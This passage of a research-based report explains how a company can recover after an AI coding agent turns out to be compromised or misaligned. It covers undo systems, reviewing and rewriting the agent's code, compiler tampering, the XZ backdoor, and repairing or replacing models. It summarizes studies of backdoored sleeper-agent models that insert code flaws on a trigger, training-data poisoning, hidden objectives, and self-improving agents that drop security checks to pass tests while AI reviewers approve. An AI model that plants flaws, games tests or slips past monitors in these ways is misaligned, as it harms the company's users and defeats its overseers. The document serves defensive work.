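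Warp (2011), by members of the same MIT research group, applies selective undo to web applications. An administrator can apply a security patch retroactively, and Warp reruns past requests on the patched program. Attacks that relied on the flaw fail in the rerun, so nobody has to find them first. Warp also replays what users did in their browsers and asks them to resolve any conflicts. On a wiki, it reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24 to 27 percent and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes of data a day.

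An attack can also spread from one machine or company to another. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich extended Retro to groups of machines in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, but only as an early prototype. Aire (2013) handles separate web services. Each service repairs its own data and sends corrections to the others, which are held if a service is offline. Aire recovered from four realistic attacks and used 19 to 30 percent more processor time. However, every service has to support it, and people still have to step in when a service can't accept a repair or rejects it, as a bank probably would if a customer's software tried to change its records.

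### How undo goes wrong

Restoring a system can lead an agent to repeat the action that the restore was supposed to undo. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that made a payment through a simulated bank and was then restored to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent had no record of the payment, so it paid again. Banks normally detect duplicates by their reference numbers, but the agent generated a new number each time. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did.

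Zheng and colleagues reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that an action would happen only once. They propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions and returning the recorded result when an agent tries to repeat one, but they haven't built this yet. A sound replacement for a compromised model could also repeat actions. For example, if the company restores an old list of unpaid invoices, the new agent may pay invoices that have since been paid. Staff should therefore compare restored records with bank statements before they let any agent make payments.

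A rollback can also miss a copy of the state. To save time, some servers keep a *cache* of a model's intermediate calculations on the text it has already read. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when an application deletes part of a conversation but the server keeps the cache. In 25 of 63 tests, the deleted text still led the model to send a sensitive file to the wrong recipient. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

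Three of the seven models made no such errors, and the problem arises only if a session keeps its cache after the deletion. The problem matters most when an uncompromised agent has read something harmful and will keep working. Shutting down a compromised model and discarding its sessions also removes its cache.

A complete rollback can leave the cause of a failure in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model classified 35 as recoverable by restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error. It attributed 56 to a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A compromised model's fault is in its weights, so restoring a snapshot of its work won't remove it.

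Compensating actions can also fail. A refund may go to a closed account, or a supplier may have shipped the goods before the cancellation arrives. People may also have acted on the agent's output. If managers closed a shop because of a false sales report, correcting the report won't reopen the shop. Retro handles a simple version of this problem by sending users a comparison when repair changes what they would have seen on their screens. A company could similarly send corrected figures to everyone who received the report, but the recipients would still have to decide what to do about them.

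### What still works when the model can't be trusted

AgentRewind and Planarian were designed mainly for an agent that makes an honest mistake and soon tries again. AgentRewind lets the agent decide when to rewind and which checkpoint to use. Planarian also lets users and the software around the agent make these choices. A compromised model might never request a rollback, or might choose a checkpoint that preserves something it planted. Both tools keep information about the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. If the model is compromised, staff should quarantine any notes it wrote instead of giving them to its replacement.

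Little research addresses the longer-term problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that retain information between sessions and calls rollback the rarest capability. The field has concentrated on helping agents accumulate and retrieve information.

Old snapshots are useful if the company still has them and the agent couldn't alter them. After six months, it is usually better to compare a snapshot with the current system than to restore it in full. If 30 of a server's 400 settings have changed since the snapshot, staff can review those 30 and put back the old values where necessary. The comparison works even if the agent's report of its changes is false.

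Saved database values are useful for the same reason, if a separate program recorded them and the agent had no other way to change the database. Suppose the agent changed 20,000 customer records and somebody else has since edited 3,000 of them. Software could reverse the other 17,000 automatically. At two minutes each, the remaining 3,000 would take one person about 12 working days. But automatic reversal would also remove the agent's correct changes, such as customers' new addresses, so the company first has to decide which kinds of change it is willing to lose.

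Actions still waiting in a staging area are easy to cancel. Payments and orders that have already gone out have to be offset by another transaction, such as a refund or return, which becomes less likely to succeed as return periods expire. The company should get its list of these transactions from banks and suppliers, because a compromised agent may have omitted some from its own records.

Selective undo suffers most from a long suspect period. *System-level Support for Intrusion Recovery* (Bacs, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2012) observes that recovery gets harder the longer an intrusion goes unnoticed, because its effects mix with those of legitimate programs. Retro's designers assumed that administrators would quickly notice any intrusion that affected the whole system. Otherwise, Retro would have to rerun much of the system's history and ask people to resolve many conflicts. This would probably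 happen with an agent that had administered servers and run software builds for six months. Retro also needs the operating system, logs and checkpoints to be intact, and an agent with administrator rights may have changed them.

AI models are also harder to replay than ordinary programs. Warp can rerun old requests on a patched program because most requests should produce the same result as before. A sound model given six months of the company's old requests would write different code for nearly all of them, so the differences would not show which of the original changes were harmful.

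Selective undo becomes practical again if evidence narrows down which runs are suspect. If the company can show that only three of the agent's runs encountered the trigger, it can remove what those runs did and replay the later work of people and ordinary programs. It would still have to review any later agent work that depended on those runs, or have a sound model redo it.

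## What can be done about code the agent wrote?

The software company in the running example can easily retrieve its code from the day before the agent started work, but much of the product would no longer run without the agent's code.

Suppose the agent wrote a function in January to calculate discounts. In March an employee built a checkout page that uses the function, and in May the agent moved all discounts into a new database table. If the company reverts the January change, the checkout page stops working. If it reverts only the May change, the older code reads discounts from a table that has been out of date since May. Git warns of a conflict only when later edits changed the same or nearby lines, so it might revert either change without a warning.

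Reverting still makes sense for changes so recent that little depends on them, and for features nobody uses. The company has to review, replace or isolate the rest of the agent's code, and there may be a lot of it.

### How much code AI writes and how much people review

Estimates of the share of code that AI writes differ widely because they count different things. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, counts *pull requests*, which are sets of proposed changes to a project. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

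Developers at more than 400 companies estimated that AI wrote 51.9 percent of code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4 percent in the first, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). DX, which measures developers' productivity, treats these estimates as a measure of how much coding people hand to AI. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code as of April 2026, and engineers had to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

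Code written by agents is often merged without independent human review, at least in public projects. *Coding Agents* (Amplifying, 2026) sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents in significant repositories between July 16 and August 14, 2026, and found that 54.5 percent had no human reviewer other than the author. The share was 20.5 percent for GitHub Copilot and 55.6 percent for Claude Code.

A larger sample from 2025 gives a higher figure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents, including some that projects never merged. About 61 percent received no review, and another 23 percent received reviews only from AI. Agents may not be the reason, though, because in repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, about 70 percent of the agents' and 69 percent of the people's had no human review.

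Companies may be stricter, since LeadDev reports that 57 percent of organizations require people to review all AI-generated code. But Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, based on data from 22,000 developers, found that teams merged 31.3 percent more pull requests without any review when their use of AI was highest than when it was lowest. Faros does not give the share of pull requests merged without review when AI use was lowest.

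Approval records can also make human review look more common than it was. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the fintech startup where he is technical lead. From October 3, 2026, every change to the main code except those by dependency bots had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of 263 cases (27 percent), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. The agent was sometimes passing on his decision and sometimes deciding for itself, and he kept no record of which. After a compromise, a company should therefore count an old approval as a review only if it can show that a person read the change.

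### Four remedies compared

The times in the table assume 6,000 agent changes and 15 engineers working a total of 120 hours a day, as in the earlier example. They also assume that rewriting a change by hand takes four hours, and that the company runs 40 services, each taking two days' work to isolate. These figures are invented, but the times differ so much between remedies that better estimates probably wouldn't change their order.

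| Remedy | Work | Time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | Little at first, then rebuilding whatever the company still needs | Hours to revert, possibly months to rebuild | Old security holes return |
| Re-review | 3,000 hours | 25 working days | Flaws that reviewers miss |
| Rewrite by hand | 24,000 hours | 200 working days | New mistakes, and flaws carried over from the specification |
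| Rewrite with an independent model | Specifications, computing and about 3,000 hours of review | At least 25 working days | As above, plus any fault in the new model |
| Isolate | 80 days' work | Just over 5 working days | Every flaw remains, but can do less harm |

Re-reviewing the agent's code preserves the most work, but it competes with everything else the engineers have to review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in a study of 718 firms that review times increased after firms adopted coding agents. Stopping the compromised agent would free some reviewers by reducing the flow of new code.

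Reviewers can save time by reading only what is left of the agent's work. At DX's median of 72 lines per pull request, 6,000 changes come to 432,000 lines. If later edits have removed a third of those lines, 288,000 remain, and reviewing them would take about 17 working days instead of 25. The evidence on how much survives is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research showing that developers modify agents' code less often than people's. Faros found that the ratio of deleted to added lines rose by 861 percent as teams used more AI, but it could not tell whether the deleted lines were recent AI code or much older code. The company can check its own code history instead of relying on either finding.

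A rewrite needs a specification of what the code should do, and the compromised agent may have written the only one. In that case, one group of engineers can read the old code and describe its intended behavior, and another group, or a model, can write the replacement from that description without seeing the original. This takes longer than asking a model to clean up the existing code, but a model that sees the original may copy a planted flaw. If a model writes the replacement, it should come from a different supplier than the compromised one.

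Even an uncompromised model writes insecure code fairly often. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that their code passed its security tests 56 percent of the time. No attacker knows about these accidental flaws in advance, but attackers could still find them. A rewrite therefore needs review too, although reviewers no longer have to assume that the author was trying to deceive them.

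To estimate how long rewriting by hand would take, the company could use a method from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gives an AI model the history of each merged pull request and asks how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce the same result without AI. The estimates would help the company choose which parts to rewrite, since a module that would take 40 hours to rewrite but only three to review is a poor candidate.

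Isolation means running suspect code with as little access as possible until someone replaces it. For example, a service that turns sales data into charts can run with a read-only copy of the data and no internet access or passwords. A flaw could still produce a false chart, but it couldn't send the data to an outsider. Isolation works badly for code whose purpose is to grant access, such as the login service, because the code can't do its job without that power.

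The company will probably need all these remedies for different parts of the code. It makes sense to isolate as much as possible in the first week to limit the harm while the slower work goes on. Isolated code needs a replacement date, though, or it may stay in use indefinitely.

### What to review first

Reviewers should check login and permission code first. A flaw there could expose everything the code protects, and it may be a single wrong condition in a long file. Reviewers should also check existing accounts and permissions, since fixing the code does not remove an account that someone created through the flaw.

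The build and release systems are next, because they could put a flaw back into code that reviewers have cleaned. Administrators can start replacing these systems while other engineers review the login code, and should finish before the company releases any corrected software.

There is usually far less cryptographic code, and the company should replace any that the agent wrote with a well-known library if it can. It also needs to replace any keys the suspect code generated, because if a flaw made them easy to guess, fixing the code won't change that.

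After that, staff can turn to dependencies, the outside packages the product uses. They need to check that each package the agent added or updated is the genuine one from the expected publisher, and remove any the product does not need. They can review the rest of the code later, starting with code that handles customers' data or input from the internet and ending with code for things like internal reports.

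Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 changes fall into the four priority groups, and two engineers each spend an hour reviewing every one. That takes 2,000 hours, or about 17 working days for the team. Reviewing each of the other 5,000 once, for half an hour, takes another 21 days. The total of 38 days is longer than the original 25, but the company has checked the most dangerous code twice by day 17 and can keep much of the rest isolated until it is reviewed.

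### How often reviewers find planted flaws

The half hour allowed here for reviewing each change should be enough for most changes, but not for very large ones. A study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published by the software company Smart Bear in 2006, recommended reading fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, because faster reviewers found fewer defects. A reviewer who spent half an hour on a change of median size would read 144 lines an hour.

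A reviewer who reads code slowly can still miss flaws. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None found every confirmed flaw, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. A flaw that a capable model had disguised would probably be harder to find. Both engineers at Manji's startup said their reviews mattered when they checked a change against something outside the changed code. For a permission check, that might be the company's written policy on who may see which records.

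Software can find some backdoors by running the code. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that uses *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching what it does. Lily records the types of request that the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It reports a possible backdoor when an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the previous version doesn't make on the same input.

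Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source projects, allowing ten minutes for each check. On average, it detected 90 percent of backdoors in individual commits and 83 percent in full releases, though the 90 percent figure is based on only 13 backdoored commits. False alarm rates were 0.2 percent for safe commits and 4.3 percent for safe releases. Lily narrowed its reports to fewer than a dozen lines, even when a release had changed millions.

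At that false alarm rate, checking 6,000 changes would take 1,000 hours of computing but very little human work, because it would produce only about 12 false alarms. But Lily compares two versions, so it misses any backdoor that both contain. The company would therefore have to start from its clean point and work forward through the six months. It should also generate new test inputs, because the agent may have tampered with the existing ones. Some flaws might not change the program's requests to the operating system. For example, a faulty permission check that shows one customer another's invoice could make the same requests as a correct one.

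AI models can review thousands of changes quickly, but common measures of their work don't show how often they would find a backdoor. After Anthropic introduced AI review, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found that projects merged 45 percent of pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers and 68 percent of those with comments only from people. Neither source counts hidden flaws that the reviewers missed.

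Even a very good reviewer will often miss something when there are several flaws to find. Suppose the compromised model planted ten, and a review finds each with probability 0.95. If the results are independent, then:

> chance of finding all ten = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

There is a 40 percent chance that at least one flaw remains. At Lily's detection rate of 90 percent, the chance of finding all ten is 35 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, a review would need about a 99.5 percent chance of catching each flaw.

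Misses are often correlated. If the model used the same trick ten times, a reviewer who recognizes it will probably find every instance, and one who doesn't may find none. In the extreme case, there is a 95 percent chance of finding all ten flaws and a 5 percent chance of missing all ten. The average number missed is still half a flaw, the same as if the misses were independent, but a bad result is much worse because all ten flaws stay in the code. Finding one flaw is therefore a reason to search all the code for others like it.

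Correlation also makes a second reviewer less useful, because both reviewers may miss the same flaws. A second reviewer who also finds 95 percent of flaws, independently of the first, would raise the chance of finding all ten from 60 to about 98 percent. If the second reviewer catches only half of what the first one missed, the chance is 78 percent. If both always miss the same flaws, it stays at 60 percent. Two copies of one AI model are likely to miss similar flaws, so a person, a different supplier's model and a fuzzing tool would work better together.

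The company can measure its reviewers by hiding harmless test flaws in copies of its code. If a reviewer finds 59 out of 59, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the reviewer catches at least 95 percent of flaws of that kind. It still won't know how well the reviewer does on flaws that are harder to spot than the ones its engineers thought of.

### When the build tools may be compromised

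Even a perfect review of the source code could miss tampering in the program that customers run. A *compiler* translates the source code into that program, and the agent in the example controlled the system that did this.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the danger in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserts a secret password into the login program whenever the compiler translates it. The second inserts both additions into any new compiler built from the compiler's own source code. Once the corrupted compiler is in use, its author can delete the additions from the source code, and anyone who compiles the clean source with it will still get a corrupted compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who process it with untrusted tools.

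An agent with control of a build server could use a simpler method, as the intruders did in the SolarWinds compromise. Their software replaced one source file while the build was running and restored the original afterwards, so developers who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

David A. Wheeler developed a check for Thompson's attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It uses a second compiler from an independent source. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s and the independent compiler T, and write T(s) for the program that T produces from s:

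> X = T(s)
>
> Y = X(s)
>
> If Y is identical to A, then A matches its source code.

X and A will look different because different compilers produced them. But if A has not been tampered with, they should behave the same way, since both come from the same source, s. They should therefore produce identical results when they compile s again. This assumes that A was originally compiled by itself from s, and that compiling the same code twice gives the same result.

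If Y and A match, then the source code accounts for everything in A, unless T has the same hidden additions. T can have other faults without invalidating the check, but it would have to come from outside the company and run on a machine that the agent never administered. A match does not show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it. The check also covers only the compiler, and the agent could have altered the scripts or packages that the build system uses.

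Most companies don't write their own compilers, so they can download the compiler again from its publisher, compare its digest with the published one and install it on a new build server. Wheeler's check is worth the effort mainly for an organization that makes compilers or has reason to suspect its supplier.

A more generally useful check is a *reproducible build*, which produces an identical program whenever someone repeats it with the same source, tools and instructions. Developers first have to remove incidental differences, such as the date that many build tools write into a program. The company can then build its product on a new server and compare the result with what the agent's server produced. If they match, the agent's server added nothing that the new server didn't also add.

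A match is reliable only to the extent that the two servers are separate. If both use a corrupted compiler or package that the agent supplied, they will produce the same harmful program. A harmful instruction in the build script would also run on both, so staff have to review the script as carefully as the product. A mismatch needs investigation, but the only difference may be a date.

If the company cannot make its builds reproducible quickly, it can stop using the old programs, rebuild everything from reviewed source on the new server, and release the new versions. It would never learn whether the agent had tampered with the old programs, so it might not know whether to warn customers who ran them.

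### How far back the XZ maintainers went

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins found that its two newest releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor. The person responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer. As with a compromised agent, most of Jia Tan's work looked useful, and nobody knew how much of it was safe.

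People who depended on XZ had to decide which earlier version to return to. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, chose 5.4.5, released the previous November. FreeBSD, another operating system, did the same on April 5, although the backdoor did not affect it, according to the commit message quoted in *Backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to SSH server compromise*. Returning to 5.4.5 removed the known backdoor with little disruption, because that version was only a few months old.

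But 5.4.5 also contained work by the attacker, Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records Jia Tan merging changes directly into the project in December 2022, almost a year before that version. Joey Hess, a longtime Debian developer, proposed going back to 5.3.1. He noted that Debian would have to reapply later security fixes and that other software had come to rely on functions missing from the older version. Debian stayed with 5.4.5, accepting some of the attacker's work while others examined it.

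Lasse Collin (Larhzu), the original maintainer of XZ, chose to review the code and move forward. In *xz backdoor*, he writes that he considered removing the malicious files from the project's history, which would have meant dropping eight commits. The main benefit would have been stopping antivirus programs from flagging the files. They were harmless without code that Jia Tan had added only to the release packages, so Collin left the history alone. He also checked the main XZ history on GitHub and found no sign that anyone had rewritten it. Another copy of the code was on his own server, which Jia Tan had never been able to access.

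The review also found sabotage outside the release packages. Two days after the backdoor became public, Velvindron (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one of Jia Tan's commits had disabled a sandbox, a feature that limits what a program can do. Rebuilding the releases from the project's stored source would have removed the backdoor but left the sandbox disabled.

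On May 29, two months after the discovery, Collin published a clean version, 5.6.2, and the first complete edition of his review notes. XZ is a small project, and he knew its code better than anyone. He also knew which account to suspect, whereas a company whose agent committed code through employees' accounts would first have to work out which changes the agent made.

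## Can the model be repaired, and when is it safe to resume?

Besides cleaning up what the agent did to the code, the company has to decide which model will do the work from now on. A company that used the agent through a supplier's online service can only switch to another version or another supplier. The supplier, or a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, has the weights and so can also retrain the model or try to repair it.

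| Option | What someone must know | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | When the fault entered | Lost improvements | The earlier version has the fault too |
| Retrain | Which data or rewards caused the fault | Possibly months of computing for a large model | The cause is still in the data or the training method |
| Remove the fault from the existing weights | What the fault is and, ideally, what triggers it | Some training and a lot of testing | The fault stays but becomes harder to see |
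| Replace the model | Where the replacement came from | Adapting and retesting everything that used the old model | The new model has faults of its own, or finds what the old one left behind |

Replacing the model is usually the best choice for a customer, because it doesn't require understanding the fault. Suppliers have more reason to try to repair the model, since they may have many products built on the same weights.

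### Going back or starting again

Going back to an earlier version helps only if the fault entered after that version was made, as it did with the GPT-4o update. But suppliers often build several releases on one base model, which is produced by *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. If an attacker planted a backdoor in that text, every release built on the base model may have it, including the earlier ones.

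A supplier that knows the trigger can test old checkpoints to find the first one that contains the backdoor. If it has 64 checkpoints in order, it can test the middle one, rule out half, and repeat. This takes six tests, as long as the backdoor never disappeared after it first appeared. If the supplier doesn't know the trigger, normal behavior in an old checkpoint is weak evidence that it is clean, because the compromised version behaved normally too.

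Retraining on data believed to be clean can still produce a model with a backdoor, because very little bad data can be enough to plant one. Souly, Rando and colleagues showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

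Cleaning the data doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the same experiments, 100 documents did not reliably plant the backdoor, so a filter that caught 60 percent of the 250 would have been roughly enough to make the attack unreliable. An attacker who expected a filter could plant more documents, and with 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96 percent to leave only 100. The experiments used a simple, harmless behavior, so the number of documents needed to make a model write subtly flawed code could be quite different.

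A misaligned model's training data may contain no bad documents to remove. If training reinforced the bad behavior, as it sometimes did at OpenAI, retraining on the same tasks could produce the same behavior. The supplier then has to change what the training rewards.

### Removing the fault from the weights

The best-known evidence against repair is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (January 2024). They trained models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, which included rewarding good behavior and training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. The second method sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved better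 in tests but just as badly when the real trigger appeared.

That result is nearly three years old, and the safety training it tested was not designed to remove backdoors. More specialized methods do better. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a trigger makes a model's internal calculations change abruptly from one layer to the next, while ordinary text produces smoother changes. It slightly disturbs ordinary inputs and trains the model to keep the changes between layers smooth anyway. This requires a small set of clean examples but no knowledge of the trigger. On models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, it greatly reduced the success of several kinds of backdoor, including one that inserted code, while largely preserving the models' usefulness.

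The researchers could measure this success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A company that applied the same method to a model with an unknown trigger would have no direct way to tell whether it had worked, because a model that still had its backdoor would pass the company's tests just as a repaired one would.

Misalignment that shows up in ordinary tests can be much easier to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied models that had started giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. Because the models had misbehaved in ordinary tests, the researchers could use such tests to see when the problem had gone. These tests could not confirm a repair in a model that behaves well whenever it detects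 signs of a test.

Access to the model matters a great deal when its aim is hidden. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send the model questions failed. Most customers can also only send questions.

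### Looking for a backdoor

Scanners try to find a backdoor without knowing what it does. One early approach was to watch the model's internal activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied a simple statistical test to that activity to predict when the *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. The test scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but they cautioned that backdoors planted for research might be unusually easy to see this way.

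In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. It relies on three signs that a model has a backdoor:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
- It tends to reproduce pieces of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- It often responds to partial or garbled versions of the trigger.

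The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorized text, then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how well they fit the three signs. It requires no further training or knowledge of the harmful behavior, and it only runs the model forwards, which limits the compute it needs.

Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on open models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. The company reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms, but its announcement gives no percentages. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer of an online service can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that cause varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and these would worry a software company most. The largest model tested is also far smaller than the leading models of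 2026.

If a scanner recovers the trigger, investigators have to search the logs for variations of it too. In some models, a single token (a word or part of one) from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, so investigators who search only for the exact phrase could wrongly clear some runs.

A supplier that already knows its model has a backdoor gains little from scanning that model to decide whether to trust it. Scanning is more useful for checking a possible replacement and the models derived from the compromised one.

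### Fine-tuned copies, adapters and memories

A fine-tuned copy starts from the compromised weights and changes them. Since the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, a company shouldn't expect a few days of training on customer-support conversations to remove one. Fine-tuning also changes the digest of the weights, so a search for the original file won't find the copies. Even OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint for several days. The company therefore needs a record of each model's parent.

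An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that specializes a larger model. Deleting the adapter doesn't fix a fault in the larger model, and replacing the larger model may not fix a fault that someone planted in the adapter. Adapters are usually made for one larger model, so a company that replaces that model would normally retrain them on data it has checked.

Memories and saved instructions can affect a replacement model even if it shares no weights with the compromised one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that a stored item can have no effect for a long time, then regain its influence when an agent retrieves it or moves it to a new system. This is another reason to keep the old agent's notes away from its replacement.

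The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), which studied three research agents that repeatedly test themselves on coding tasks and then rewrite their own tools or instructions to do better. The weights of the underlying models never change. Roesner and Kohno gave the agents tasks that they could pass only by leaving out a standard security check. Some of the agents then began leaving out the check in ordinary work too, where there was no reason to.

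The agents kept writing flawed code after the tasks were replaced with clean ones. One agent, SICA, wrote flawed code in all 30 of its trials on ordinary tasks, both before and after four more rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks. A modified version of another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, went from 30 flawed solutions to 28 after nine more rounds. Nine rounds on a general security test reduced the number only to 27. Nine rounds on tasks that specifically penalized this flaw reduced it to 8, which still left more than a quarter of the code insecure.

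These results have limits. Roesner and Kohno had to alter the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions before the attack worked on it, though SICA needed no such change. They also focused on one well-known flaw, and the attack failed with some models and some other flaws.

Clean practice failed because the clean tasks didn't penalize the missing check, so an agent could get full marks and stay contaminated. The targeted tasks worked better, but someone had to know about the flaw to write them. Restoring the original agents, from before any self-improvement, would have been simpler. They never left out the check in 15 trials on similar tasks. In this case the fault had entered late, and an untouched earlier version existed.

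Replacing the underlying model would have been less reliable. One model wrote a tool that produced insecure code by default. It never used the tool, but another model given the same set of tools might. Replacing a model therefore also requires replacing or reviewing its tools and instructions.

### Models trained on the agent's output

The company's customer-support model is a different kind of descendant because it learned from documentation the agent wrote. If it learned something harmful that the text states, such as advice to use an insecure setting, reviewers could find that by reading the documentation. But a model can also pick up traits from text that shows no sign of them.

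Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" copy of the original model on those lists. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favorite animal rose from about 12 percent to more than 60 percent. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student when the researchers had a teacher trained to misbehave write number lists and then removed numbers with unpleasant associations. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of a set of open questions, compared with less than 1 percent for ordinary models.

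The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting point, and a little mathematics shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *t*. Let *J* be the table that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by *Jt*. When the student takes one small step toward imitating that output, its weights change by

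> s = ηJᵀJt

where *η* is the size of the step and *Jᵀ* is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

> t · s = η|Jt|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the text is about. Training the student to imitate the teacher on lists of numbers moves its weights toward the teacher's, so it picks up the trait too. If the student started from different weights, the same change *t* would have a different effect in its network, so the argument would no longer hold.

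The experimental results were consistent with this. Traits generally did not pass between models with different starting points, but they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which shared one despite their different names. Customers can't tell from product names whether two models share a starting point, so they should ask the supplier.

If the support model has a different base from the agent, the company can concentrate on reading the documentation for harmful content. If they share a base, reading isn't enough, and it is safer to retrain the support model from an uncompromised base on text the agent didn't write. This retraining is a precaution, because these experiments transferred general traits instead of backdoors with triggers and don't show how likely a backdoor is to spread this way. It is reasonable for a small support model and harder to justify for an expensive one.

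### Official guidance on restarting

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they apply especially to models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

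Only one of the ten is about recovery, and it calls for verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. This suits a developer testing a model that nobody expects to be fully trustworthy. It is not enough for a company that wants to use the model's work, because even a perfectly contained agent can write code with a hidden flaw that the company then installs.

The guidance covers *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. This definition would include a misaligned model. A footnote excludes backdoors as a primary cause of control incidents, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat what an intentionally backdoored model does as instructed by the attacker. A backdoored model would probably still count as a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition. On the day of discovery, the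 company may not know whether its model is misaligned or backdoored, but it shouldn't wait to find out before starting the cleanup.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want company leaders to be told the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also recommend outside auditors and warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. However, Johnson reports that METR's president told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

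SICA, an agent that modifies itself, is a small example of what can go wrong. Three AI reviewers had to approve every change. Roesner and Kohno found that in some runs all three endorsed leaving out the security check everywhere, and their only objections were about complexity and testing. In another run, the agent itself described leaving out the check as bad security practice and proposed a fix, but the instruction to leave it out stayed because it helped the agent pass its tests.

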